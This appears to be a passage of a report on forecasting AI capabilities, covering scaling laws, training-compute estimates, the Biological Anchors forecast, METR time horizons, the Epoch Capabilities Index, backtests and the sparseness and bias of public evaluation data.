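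Krajewski and colleagues also excluded results less than 5 points above chance from their fit, because they are noisy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that in other recent work, too, a simple law fits accuracy once a task is above chance. It also lists cases where forecasting performance by way of loss failed. The optimistic and pessimistic results are therefore compatible. A forecaster can often predict how a model will improve at something that smaller models already do a little. It is much harder to predict when models will start to do something they can't do at all, which is often what a government or a safety researcher most wants to know.

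### The developer's position and the outsider's

OpenAI had a controlled series of models, which outsiders lack, and used it to predict GPT-4's coding performance as well as its loss. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python functions, and registered the predictions before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

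The missing 15 problems matter because OpenAI could estimate pass rates only for problems that smaller models solved at least occasionally. Its method therefore also could not forecast abilities that smaller models lacked entirely. The report also describes a trend that reversed. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a task called Hindsight Neglect, so a simple extrapolation would have forecast a poor result for GPT-4, but it did well. Because OpenAI chose which predictions to publish, its successes show that such forecasts can work but don't establish how often they do.

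Outsiders could not repeat the exercise, since OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute and data. They have to fit curves across published models from many developers, whose methods differ. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, deal with this by giving each family of models its own rate for converting compute into ability:

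$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

$S_m$ is a short list of numbers that summarises what model $m$ can do, and $C_m$ is its training compute. The terms $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently family $f$ uses compute. The researchers calculated $S_m$ from the benchmark scores of 77 models in 21 families. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and one accounted for nearly 80%. Within each family, that one number rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

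Ruan and colleagues then used $S_m$ to predict performance on harder tasks. They report that results from models weaker than GPT-3.5 were enough to predict precisely how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, meaning a system that carries out a task over many steps. The method is valuable to outsiders because it doesn't require knowing how much compute was used to train GPT-4. But it requires GPT-4's scores on simpler tests, so GPT-4 had to exist already. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, the forecaster must guess $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ for methods she has never seen.

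In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly such fits go out of date. They collected results for about 7,000 model versions. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a curve that 98% of models should score below at a given level of pretraining compute, then checked it against models from the next period, usually three months later. On four benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept raising the boundary, so forecasts from an old curve would have been too low.

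These tests stayed within the range of compute that the earlier models had covered, so they show that a conversion from compute to scores can hold for a few months, but not whether it holds for larger models. Knowing the compute also helped less than one might expect. The compute-based curve missed its target share by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that didn't use compute.

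### Estimating the compute of a closed model

An outsider needs to know a closed model's training compute to apply any of these curves to it. If she knows the number of parameters, $p$, and training tokens, $d$, she can estimate compute with $C = 6pd$. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Developers of closed models often publish neither figure, and some systems have no usable compute estimate.

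The outsider can instead start from the hardware and multiply the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed the developer achieves, and the length of the run. In an invented example, each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second and training lasts 90 days. If the outsider knows only that the developer used 10,000 to 30,000 chips at 30% to 50% of their maximum speed, her estimate runs from $2.3 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, a fivefold range.

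How much a fivefold error matters depends on how strongly ability responds to compute. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models the relationship as

$$S = k \ln F + b$$

where $S$ is a model's score on the paper's capability scale, $F$ its training compute and $b$ the quality of its algorithms. The paper's average value for $k$ is 0.168, so a fivefold error in compute changes the predicted score by about 0.27 units. At the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, that is about six months of progress. Such an error is tolerable in a rough forecast, but it's too large for deciding which of two rival models is stronger.

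Even a perfect estimate of training compute can mislead. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in the same year. But GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting scores 2.65 on the capability scale, and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. With $k$ at 0.168, it would take about 28 times as much compute to produce that gap through compute alone. Someone who ranked the two models by training compute would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5.

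Part of the explanation is that GPT-5 works through a problem at length before answering. This uses computing power after training, so it doesn't count as training compute. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs, causes a related problem because the compute figure for the final training run leaves out the compute used for the other model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its estimates of algorithmic progress for this reason.

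### The Biological Anchors forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used compute to forecast when AGI would arrive, in a report known as Biological Anchors. She estimated how much compute AGI would require by taking a weighted average of estimates based on several comparisons, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how fast available compute would grow and how much more efficiently developers would use it. Multiplying available compute by efficiency gives effective compute. AGI becomes feasible when effective compute reaches the requirement, which she expected around the 2050s.

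Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared Cotra's inputs with newer data from Epoch AI. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how fast the price of compute would fall, so she more or less foresaw the data-centre boom. She left out the growing length of training runs. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at 30% a year, compared with 200% in the newer data.

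A simplified calculation shows how much that input matters. Suppose AGI requires a trillion times ($10^{12}$) as much effective compute as was available in 2020. This requirement is invented, but the growth rate for physical compute, 3.6-fold a year, is the one in Epoch AI's data. If $g$ is the yearly factor for algorithmic progress, the wait in years is

$$T = \frac{12}{\log_{10}(3.6\,g)}$$

With Cotra's 30% ($g = 1.3$), the wait is about 18 years. With 200% ($g = 3$), it is less than 12. The error in this one input therefore delays the predicted arrival of AGI by a little over six years.

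Cotra's main evidence was a study of image recognition by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading model from 2012, halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of roughly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly the way they could for a narrow benchmark. In the simplified calculation, using the 70% figure unchanged would have removed two to three years of the delay. The rest of the delay came from the study's 70% figure itself. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress at the frontier was much faster. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

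In 2023, Tom Davidson revised the model to include the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which also moved the median date, from 2053 to 2043.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues instead that the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI requires, and that Cotra's main error was getting this seriously wrong. In the simplified calculation, each extra factor of ten in the requirement adds about a year and a half at Cotra's slower rate of algorithmic progress. Overstating the requirement by a little more than four factors of ten would therefore delay the forecast as much as her error about algorithmic progress did. Forecasters can at least partly check growth rates along the way, but they can't check the requirement until AGI exists. Because AGI does not yet exist, the judgment that her date was about twenty years too late rests on newer forecasts.

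### How fast algorithms improve

The 200% a year used to correct Cotra is itself only one estimate among several. Each figure below is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls in a year:

| Estimate | Yearly factor | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, 2020 | 1.3 | Earlier studies, adjusted for the difficulty of AGI |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | About 1.7 | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 |
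| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's review | 3 | Newer data on AI training |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most capable models | 6 (range 1 to 50) | Many benchmarks combined |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, models with the best algorithms | 9 (range 3 to 40) | The same benchmarks |

The last two estimates track different AI models. The higher one tracks those that get the most ability out of their compute, even if a larger model is more capable overall. Most of the uncertainty in both estimates comes from $k$, the effect of compute on ability. If algorithmic quality $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. If $k$ is small, extra compute explains little of the progress, so the calculation attributes more of it to algorithms.

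*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had enough data to estimate $k$ for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. The original Llama models imply a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also had to assume that algorithms save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which they didn't have enough data to test in detail.

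Cotra's estimate of 1.3 lies inside the widest of these ranges, so the evidence that it was too low comes from the central estimates and the ranges that start at 3. For a new forecast, the disagreement among the estimates matters more than whether hers was too low. In the simplified calculation, AGI arrives almost 22 years after 2020 if the yearly factor is 1, 9 years after if it is 6, and a little over 5 years after if it is 50.

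## Trend lines fitted to past progress

A forecaster who doesn't know how a developer trains its models can still plot published results against release dates and extend the line. This method requires no estimate of compute, but it assumes that progress will continue at a steady pace, and the forecast depends heavily on which past period the forecaster uses to measure that pace. The best-known trend line tracks METR's time horizons.

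### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method begins by measuring how long tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to write a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

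An AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. It fits a curve to the results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

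A hypothetical model with $h$ = 60 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.86 would complete 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. Its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) would be 4, 1 and ¼. Because the curve uses the logarithm of task length, making a task five times as long always divides this model's odds by four. In METR's 2025 data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

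One of the method's main authors explains in a note for METR (2026) that a time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace, not how long it can work alone, and that models usually finish much faster than people. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean even odds on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

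The horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix problems. Horizons measured in maintainers' time would therefore be much shorter.

Finally, METR plots each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any one model's horizon, because unusually easy or hard tasks shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

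### How precise each horizon is

A model's estimated time horizon can depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot* gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved almost 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. METR still put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because the model solved none of the tasks between two and four hours, which pulled the curve down.

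Very easy tasks can also distort the result. To test its own assumptions, METR (2026) changed every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Across the alternative curves that METR considered reasonable, the model's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5.

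The task lengths are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some of the longest tasks probably look long only because the people who tried them were slow, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

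Equal steps on the chart also may not represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises nearly steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

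This could affect trends that start in 2023. Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Frontier models passed through the easy stretch in that period, so some of the growth may have been easier to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons.

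### The choice of window

A forecaster can extend METR's line with

$$h(t) = h_0 \times 2^{(t-t_0)/D}$$

where $h(t)$ is the forecast horizon on date $t$, $h_0$ is the horizon on the starting date $t_0$, and $D$ is the doubling time in days. The value of $D$ depends on how far back the data go. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of 228 tasks and compared doubling times from the old and new sets:

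| Models in the fit | $D$, old tasks | $D$, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The figure is 196 days rather than the 2025 paper's 207 because METR had added later models. In the first row, the value for the new tasks still uses old results for the three models from before 2023.

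Most of the difference between the doubling times of 207 and 89 days comes from starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019. On the old tasks alone, that change cuts the doubling time from 196 days to 109. The new tasks account for the rest. They lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two sets may measure slightly different trends.

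How people estimate task length can also change the slope. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, for which software engineers had estimated how long each repair would take someone who knew the code. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The engineers had underestimated the time for the easiest repairs most, which shortened the horizons of weaker models more than those of stronger ones and made progress look faster than it was.

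### A forecast for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 73 days later. METR's January table gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes. With the doubling time from the 2025 paper, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is

$$320 \times 2^{73/207} \approx 409 \text{ minutes}$$

or about 6.8 hours. With $D$ = 131 it is about 7.8 hours, and with $D$ = 89 about 9.4 hours. METR reported 11 hours 59 minutes, more than any of these.

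The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. The later result of 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) falls within that interval, so it does not establish that progress had accelerated again. According to Lee, METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes all three forecasts. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months could be real or a statistical artefact.

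The two figures are also not quite comparable, because the 320 minutes were estimated before METR corrected a mistake in its fit on 3 March 2026, and the 11 hours 59 minutes afterwards. The mistake had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and correcting it lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. If the starting value were the full 20% lower, the fastest of the three forecasts would fall from 9.4 hours to 7.5 and miss by more.

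A few tasks can also decide the result. When METR excluded its published tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, close to the slowest forecast. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

A longer period gives a somewhat better test of the old trend. In the same January table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Extending that by nine months with $D$ = 207 gives about 150 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is less than half of METR's 320 minutes and just below METR's interval. The 131-day trend gives about 254 minutes and the 89-day trend about 500. Both are inside the interval, but METR had already used Opus 4.5 to fit these two trends.

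### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's trend covers one set of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index covers many benchmarks and applies the method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes. The method has to deal with the fact that no benchmark suits every model. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, and the latest models get nearly everything right on older tests. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale:

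$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(S-d)}}$$

Here $S$ is the model's capability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models that took different tests can be compared if other models took both tests. The researchers fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at zero. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, about one unit below GPT-5.

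The capability estimates are fitted without using release dates, yet the frontier's capability rises almost in a straight line when plotted against release date. A line with one break, in April 2024, fits better. Capability rises by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it, which is 1.95 times as fast.

On its own, the break is weak evidence of a real acceleration. When the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it detected one in 38% of cases on average. They had also set a twofold threshold for detecting an acceleration, and the real data fell just short of it. METR's shorter doubling times since 2024 make a real change of pace more likely, but the two measures share many models, so they are not independent confirmation.

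The index also roughly predicts time horizons, accounting for about 85% of the variation in their logarithms. Each extra 0.1 units of capability corresponds to a horizon about 1.45 times as long, so a small error in the index produces a large error in the predicted horizon. Because the index is a single number, it also doesn't capture specialisation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its estimated capability implied, and several Claude models did worse than expected on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images as well as text.

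The 40-hour estimate for Claude Mythos that Todd derived from the index remains hard to check. When METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026, it noted that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Extrapolating percentages

Time horizons have no upper limit, but percentage scores cannot exceed 100%. If one model generation scores 50% on a benchmark and the next scores 80% a year later, extending that gain another year gives an impossible 110%.

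The usual solution is to extrapolate the logarithm of the odds. For a score $s$ between 0 and 1, the log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

If a score rises from 50% to 80% in a year, its odds rise from 1 to 4. If the log-odds keep rising by the same amount each year, the odds reach 16 the next year, a score of about 94%, and 64 the year after, a score of about 98.5%.

Extrapolating in log-odds also raises forecasts for benchmarks that models have only begun to solve. If scores rose from 2% to 8% in a year, a straight line gives 14% for the next year, while steady growth in log-odds gives 27%. People who extrapolate percentages in a straight line therefore tend to expect too little progress at the start and too much near the end.

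The formula assumes that a perfect model would score 100% and that a model with no ability would score zero. But guessing earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If the highest score that a model can legitimately reach is $c$, the forecaster should replace $1-s$ with $c-s$. This makes a large difference on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's audit suggests that legitimate scores could stall near 84%.

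### Backtests

In a backtest, the forecaster makes a forecast from the earlier data and compares it with later data that was held back. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted their formulas to the first group and forecast the second, then fitted them to the first two and forecast the third, and so on. They counted errors only for frontier models.

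Some of their methods went directly from release date or training compute to a score, using a curve that is straight in log-odds. Others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. One such measure was the Chatbot Arena rating. The other combined each model's results on several benchmarks into a single number. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error in which large misses count more:

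| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Combined benchmark result | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

The best method in the backtest used only release dates and benchmark scores. Although dates don't help to cause progress as compute does, they also reflect improvements in algorithms, which a compute figure misses. The differences between methods are uncertain because each group contained few frontier models. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead.

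*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a longer forecast by extending the frontier trend from the start of September 2024, just before the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The forecast slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new high after the cutoff was a reasoning model, so the data behind the forecast did not include the method that drove the later progress.

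A small error on the index can be a large one in practice. If a forecaster had assumed the pace from before April 2024 (0.352 units a year) when the true pace was 0.689, her forecast would be about 0.34 units too low after a year. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and by the paper's conversion it corresponds to a time horizon about 3.5 times too short.

### The forecasts for AI agents

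In their early 2025 paper, Pimpale and colleagues also used their method to forecast scores for January 2026. They chose to base these forecasts on Chatbot Arena ratings because most public frontier models had them. Their forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, for the best available harness, was about 6 percentage points above the best published score in February 2026.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too cautious because they did not account for models that use more computing power while answering. Such models did arrive, but the forecasts were still too high. The researchers had assumed that scores could rise to 100%, which the benchmark's faulty tasks made unlikely, so the miss is poor evidence that AI progressed more slowly than they expected.

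The forecast of 54% for a simple harness is harder to check, because that requires running a model from January 2026 on the same harness. A published score obtained with a better harness can't show whether the forecast was right.

The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, was probably too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected an average score of 0.73 in January 2026 and 1, the level of a human expert, around December 2026. METR includes five RE-Bench tasks in its suite and counts an attempt as a pass if it matches the average result of people who worked for about eight hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 40% of its attempts, averaged over the five tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its attempts on each of the four tasks that Opus 4.5 had sometimes failed.

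These are pass rates, not average scores, so they don't test whether the figure of 0.73 was right. But they suggest that models reached expert level on most of these tasks by February 2026, about ten months earlier than the central forecast. That date is within the researchers' 95% interval, but the interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so it would have included almost any outcome. Their RE-Bench forecast was based on eight models, which METR had tested with little elicitation. Better elicitation may explain part of the error.

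### A steady trend or a change of method

The argument for simple extrapolation is that the trend has continued through several changes of method. METR's line begins with GPT-2, which could do little more than continue a text, and runs to models that reason at length and use tools. Kwa and colleagues also fitted a trend to 2023–2025 without the very short tasks and found that it agreed with the growth since 2019. An outsider rarely knows which new method will work, but can see how fast past methods raised performance, since the line includes their effects.

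METR found no good reason to replace the exponential with another simple curve. The exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. A curve that levels off is hard to fit because METR has seen no slowing, and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted plateau. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* considers a plateau plausible, and one could still come, but past time horizons don't show when.

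Reasoning models appear to have changed the pace of progress, and a forecaster in the summer of 2024 could not have predicted that from the trend. Kwa and colleagues expect that training models to act as agents, and eventually automating AI research, would speed up future growth, while limits on compute could slow it down. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's internal capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

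It is also unclear whether reasoning models gave performance a one-time boost, after which growth will return to its old rate, or opened a line of research that will keep producing faster growth. Extrapolating the trend since 2024 assumes the faster growth will continue, while the trend since 2019 averages it with the slower growth of earlier years.

Long forecasts depend heavily on which period the trend is fitted to. Kwa and colleagues' long-run trend reaches a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in mid-2029. Their trend for 2024 and early 2025 reaches it in 2027 or even late 2026, but they had little confidence in that trend because it was based on seven models.

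Published intervals usually leave this problem out. The 80% interval around the mid-2029 date is only about two years wide, and it assumes the trend doesn't change. Kwa and colleagues say most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether results on their tasks carry over to real work. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend to tasks that take a person a year. Its bands around the projected dates reflect differences between the selected models but not the uncertainty in METR's tasks.

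METR's trend may overstate how fast AI is improving at real work, as well as how well it does now. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on messier tasks, such as those with changing surroundings or limited resources, but improve on them at a similar rate as on tidier ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can handle has grown much more slowly than METR's trend implies.

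For forecasts of a few months, the choice of window adds less error than uncertainty in the starting value. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times its estimate, and trends with doubling times of 207 and 89 days that start from that estimate take about six months to differ by as much. After that, the choice of window is the larger source of error, and a reasonable interval has to include both trends. By November 2026, a year after the release of Opus 4.5, the slower trend gives a horizon of 18 hours and the faster one about 92. Both exceed the 16 hours that METR can measure reliably, so METR can't use its current tasks to determine which trend is closer.

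## How thin the public record is

Beyond METR's own tasks, there is little public evidence to help choose between the slower and the faster trend. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but found he couldn't without strong assumptions, so he audited the evidence instead.

### An audit of 62 systems

Costa gathered public records up to 12 August 2026 on 62 AI systems. Of these, 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the trained model. He logged 144 dated events, such as releases, test results, corrections and reports of contamination, and recorded the source of each. His planned forecast needed systems with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon, and only seven had both:

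| Systems | Compute and horizon | Compute only | Horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

The record contains 43 compute estimates and 26 horizons, but they mostly cover different systems, and only seven cases are complete. A line through those seven looks smooth, but Costa doesn't treat it as a scaling law, because better algorithms, better data or changes in testing could have produced the same line.

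The audit is a preprint by a single author, who picked systems partly because they had the records his analysis needed. He lists four systems that he knows are missing from the sample. His percentages therefore describe these 62 systems, not AI systems in general.

The zero for open-weight systems is especially easy to misread. According to its update log, METR added several open-weight models in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. Costa's table probably has no horizons for these models because he took his data from Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the tasks that METR released in January 2026. Adding the older results might give him a few more complete cases, but it would mix two versions of the test.

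### Gaps that follow a pattern

In Costa's sample, the gaps in compute figures follow developers' decisions about what to disclose. Every open-weight system has a compute estimate, while 19 of the 27 closed ones have none, including every closed release from 2026. A curve based on the systems with complete data therefore describes how earlier models turned compute into ability. If newer models get more out of the same compute, the curve will underrate them, whereas figures missing by chance would make it less precise but still right on average.

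METR warns readers not to treat its time-horizon chart as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR has limited staff time. In August 2026 it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR also publishes only estimates it can stand behind, and these are harder to produce for a model that solves nearly all of METR's tasks. The chart is therefore most likely to lack the longest horizons. Unreleased models can also affect estimates. Infobae reported that METR put Anthropic's recent acceleration at 1.9 times, rather than the company's published 1.7, because METR included them.

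Statisticians have a standard correction for selective reporting, named after the economist James Heckman. It estimates the score and the decision to publish it together. The average published score differs from the average for all comparable models by

$$\text{bias} = \rho\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of scores among comparable models, and $\lambda$ depends on the share of scores that developers publish. The correlation $\rho$ is positive when models that do unusually well are more likely to have their scores published. Suppose, with invented figures, that $\sigma$ is 10 points and $\rho$ is 0.5. If developers publish half the scores, $\lambda$ is about 0.8 and the published average is about 4 points too high. If $\rho$ is zero, the missing scores cause no bias.

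Published scores alone are rarely enough to estimate $\rho$. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied the correction to an archive of results from machine-learning papers. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimate of $\rho$ hit its limit of plus or minus 1, which usually means the data can't determine it. The other five estimates differed even in sign, with 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition tests and −0.90 for machine translation. The correction needs a variable that affects whether a score is published but not the score itself. A conference's page limit might work for research papers, but it wouldn't explain why a company withholds its compute.

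Missing test scores are easier to fill in than missing compute figures. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected published scores for many models and found that two numbers per model reproduce most of the pattern in those scores. A forecaster can therefore predict roughly how a model would do on a test it hasn't taken. It also means that twenty benchmark scores for one model contain far fewer than twenty separate pieces of evidence.

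### Many results from one source

Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. That is two for each of the 26 systems with horizons, so they are presumably the 50% and 80% horizons, which METR reads off the same curve. The audit includes 16 sources, but METR's share is so large that Costa calculates an effective number of only 1.85 equally represented sources.

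Results from one programme share tasks, human timings and fitting choices, so their errors tend to go the same way. If $n$ results have equally large errors with an average correlation of $r$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent results. For 50 results and a correlation of 0.5, this gives

$$\frac{50}{1+49\times 0.5} = \frac{50}{25.5} \approx 1.96$$

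Fifty results would then count for about two independent ones. Adding more from the same programme would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which here is 2. The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and at 0.1 the 50 results would count for about 8.5. Finding the real correlation would require a second programme that tests many of the same models over time, and Costa notes that the field lacks one.

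A shared error matters less for the doubling time than for the baseline value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

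ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR's slope but doesn't independently confirm it, because it uses the tasks METR chose. ErnestScribbler also couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would look slower.

Results can also depend on one another within a single model's evaluation. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's 228 tasks belong to only 79 families of related tasks. They also found that a model's repeated attempts at one task all succeed or all fail 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than running a new one.

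Capability indexes can hide this kind of dependence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses each benchmark's average score because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight in this method without adding any new data.

### The longest tasks

METR's suite has few tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. Only five of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people 16 hours or longer. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the many short tasks don't make up for this, because the 50% horizon depends mainly on tasks that a model solves about half the time. But Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 98% of its attempts on the 82 tasks that take people up to four minutes.

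In the type of curve METR uses, the information from an attempt is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success. This is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.02 at 98%, so an attempt at one of the easy tasks provides about a thirteenth as much information as an attempt at a task with a 50% chance of success. With only five tasks, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 22 percentage points, even if the tasks were unrelated.

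METR's 95% interval for the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. The ends are about 2.7 doublings apart. That gap represents eight months of progress at METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days, or a year and a half at its original 207 days.

METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours might take 4 hours or 64. The effect on models' time horizons may be modest, though. When METR counted every task longer than eight hours as taking exactly eight, recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%.

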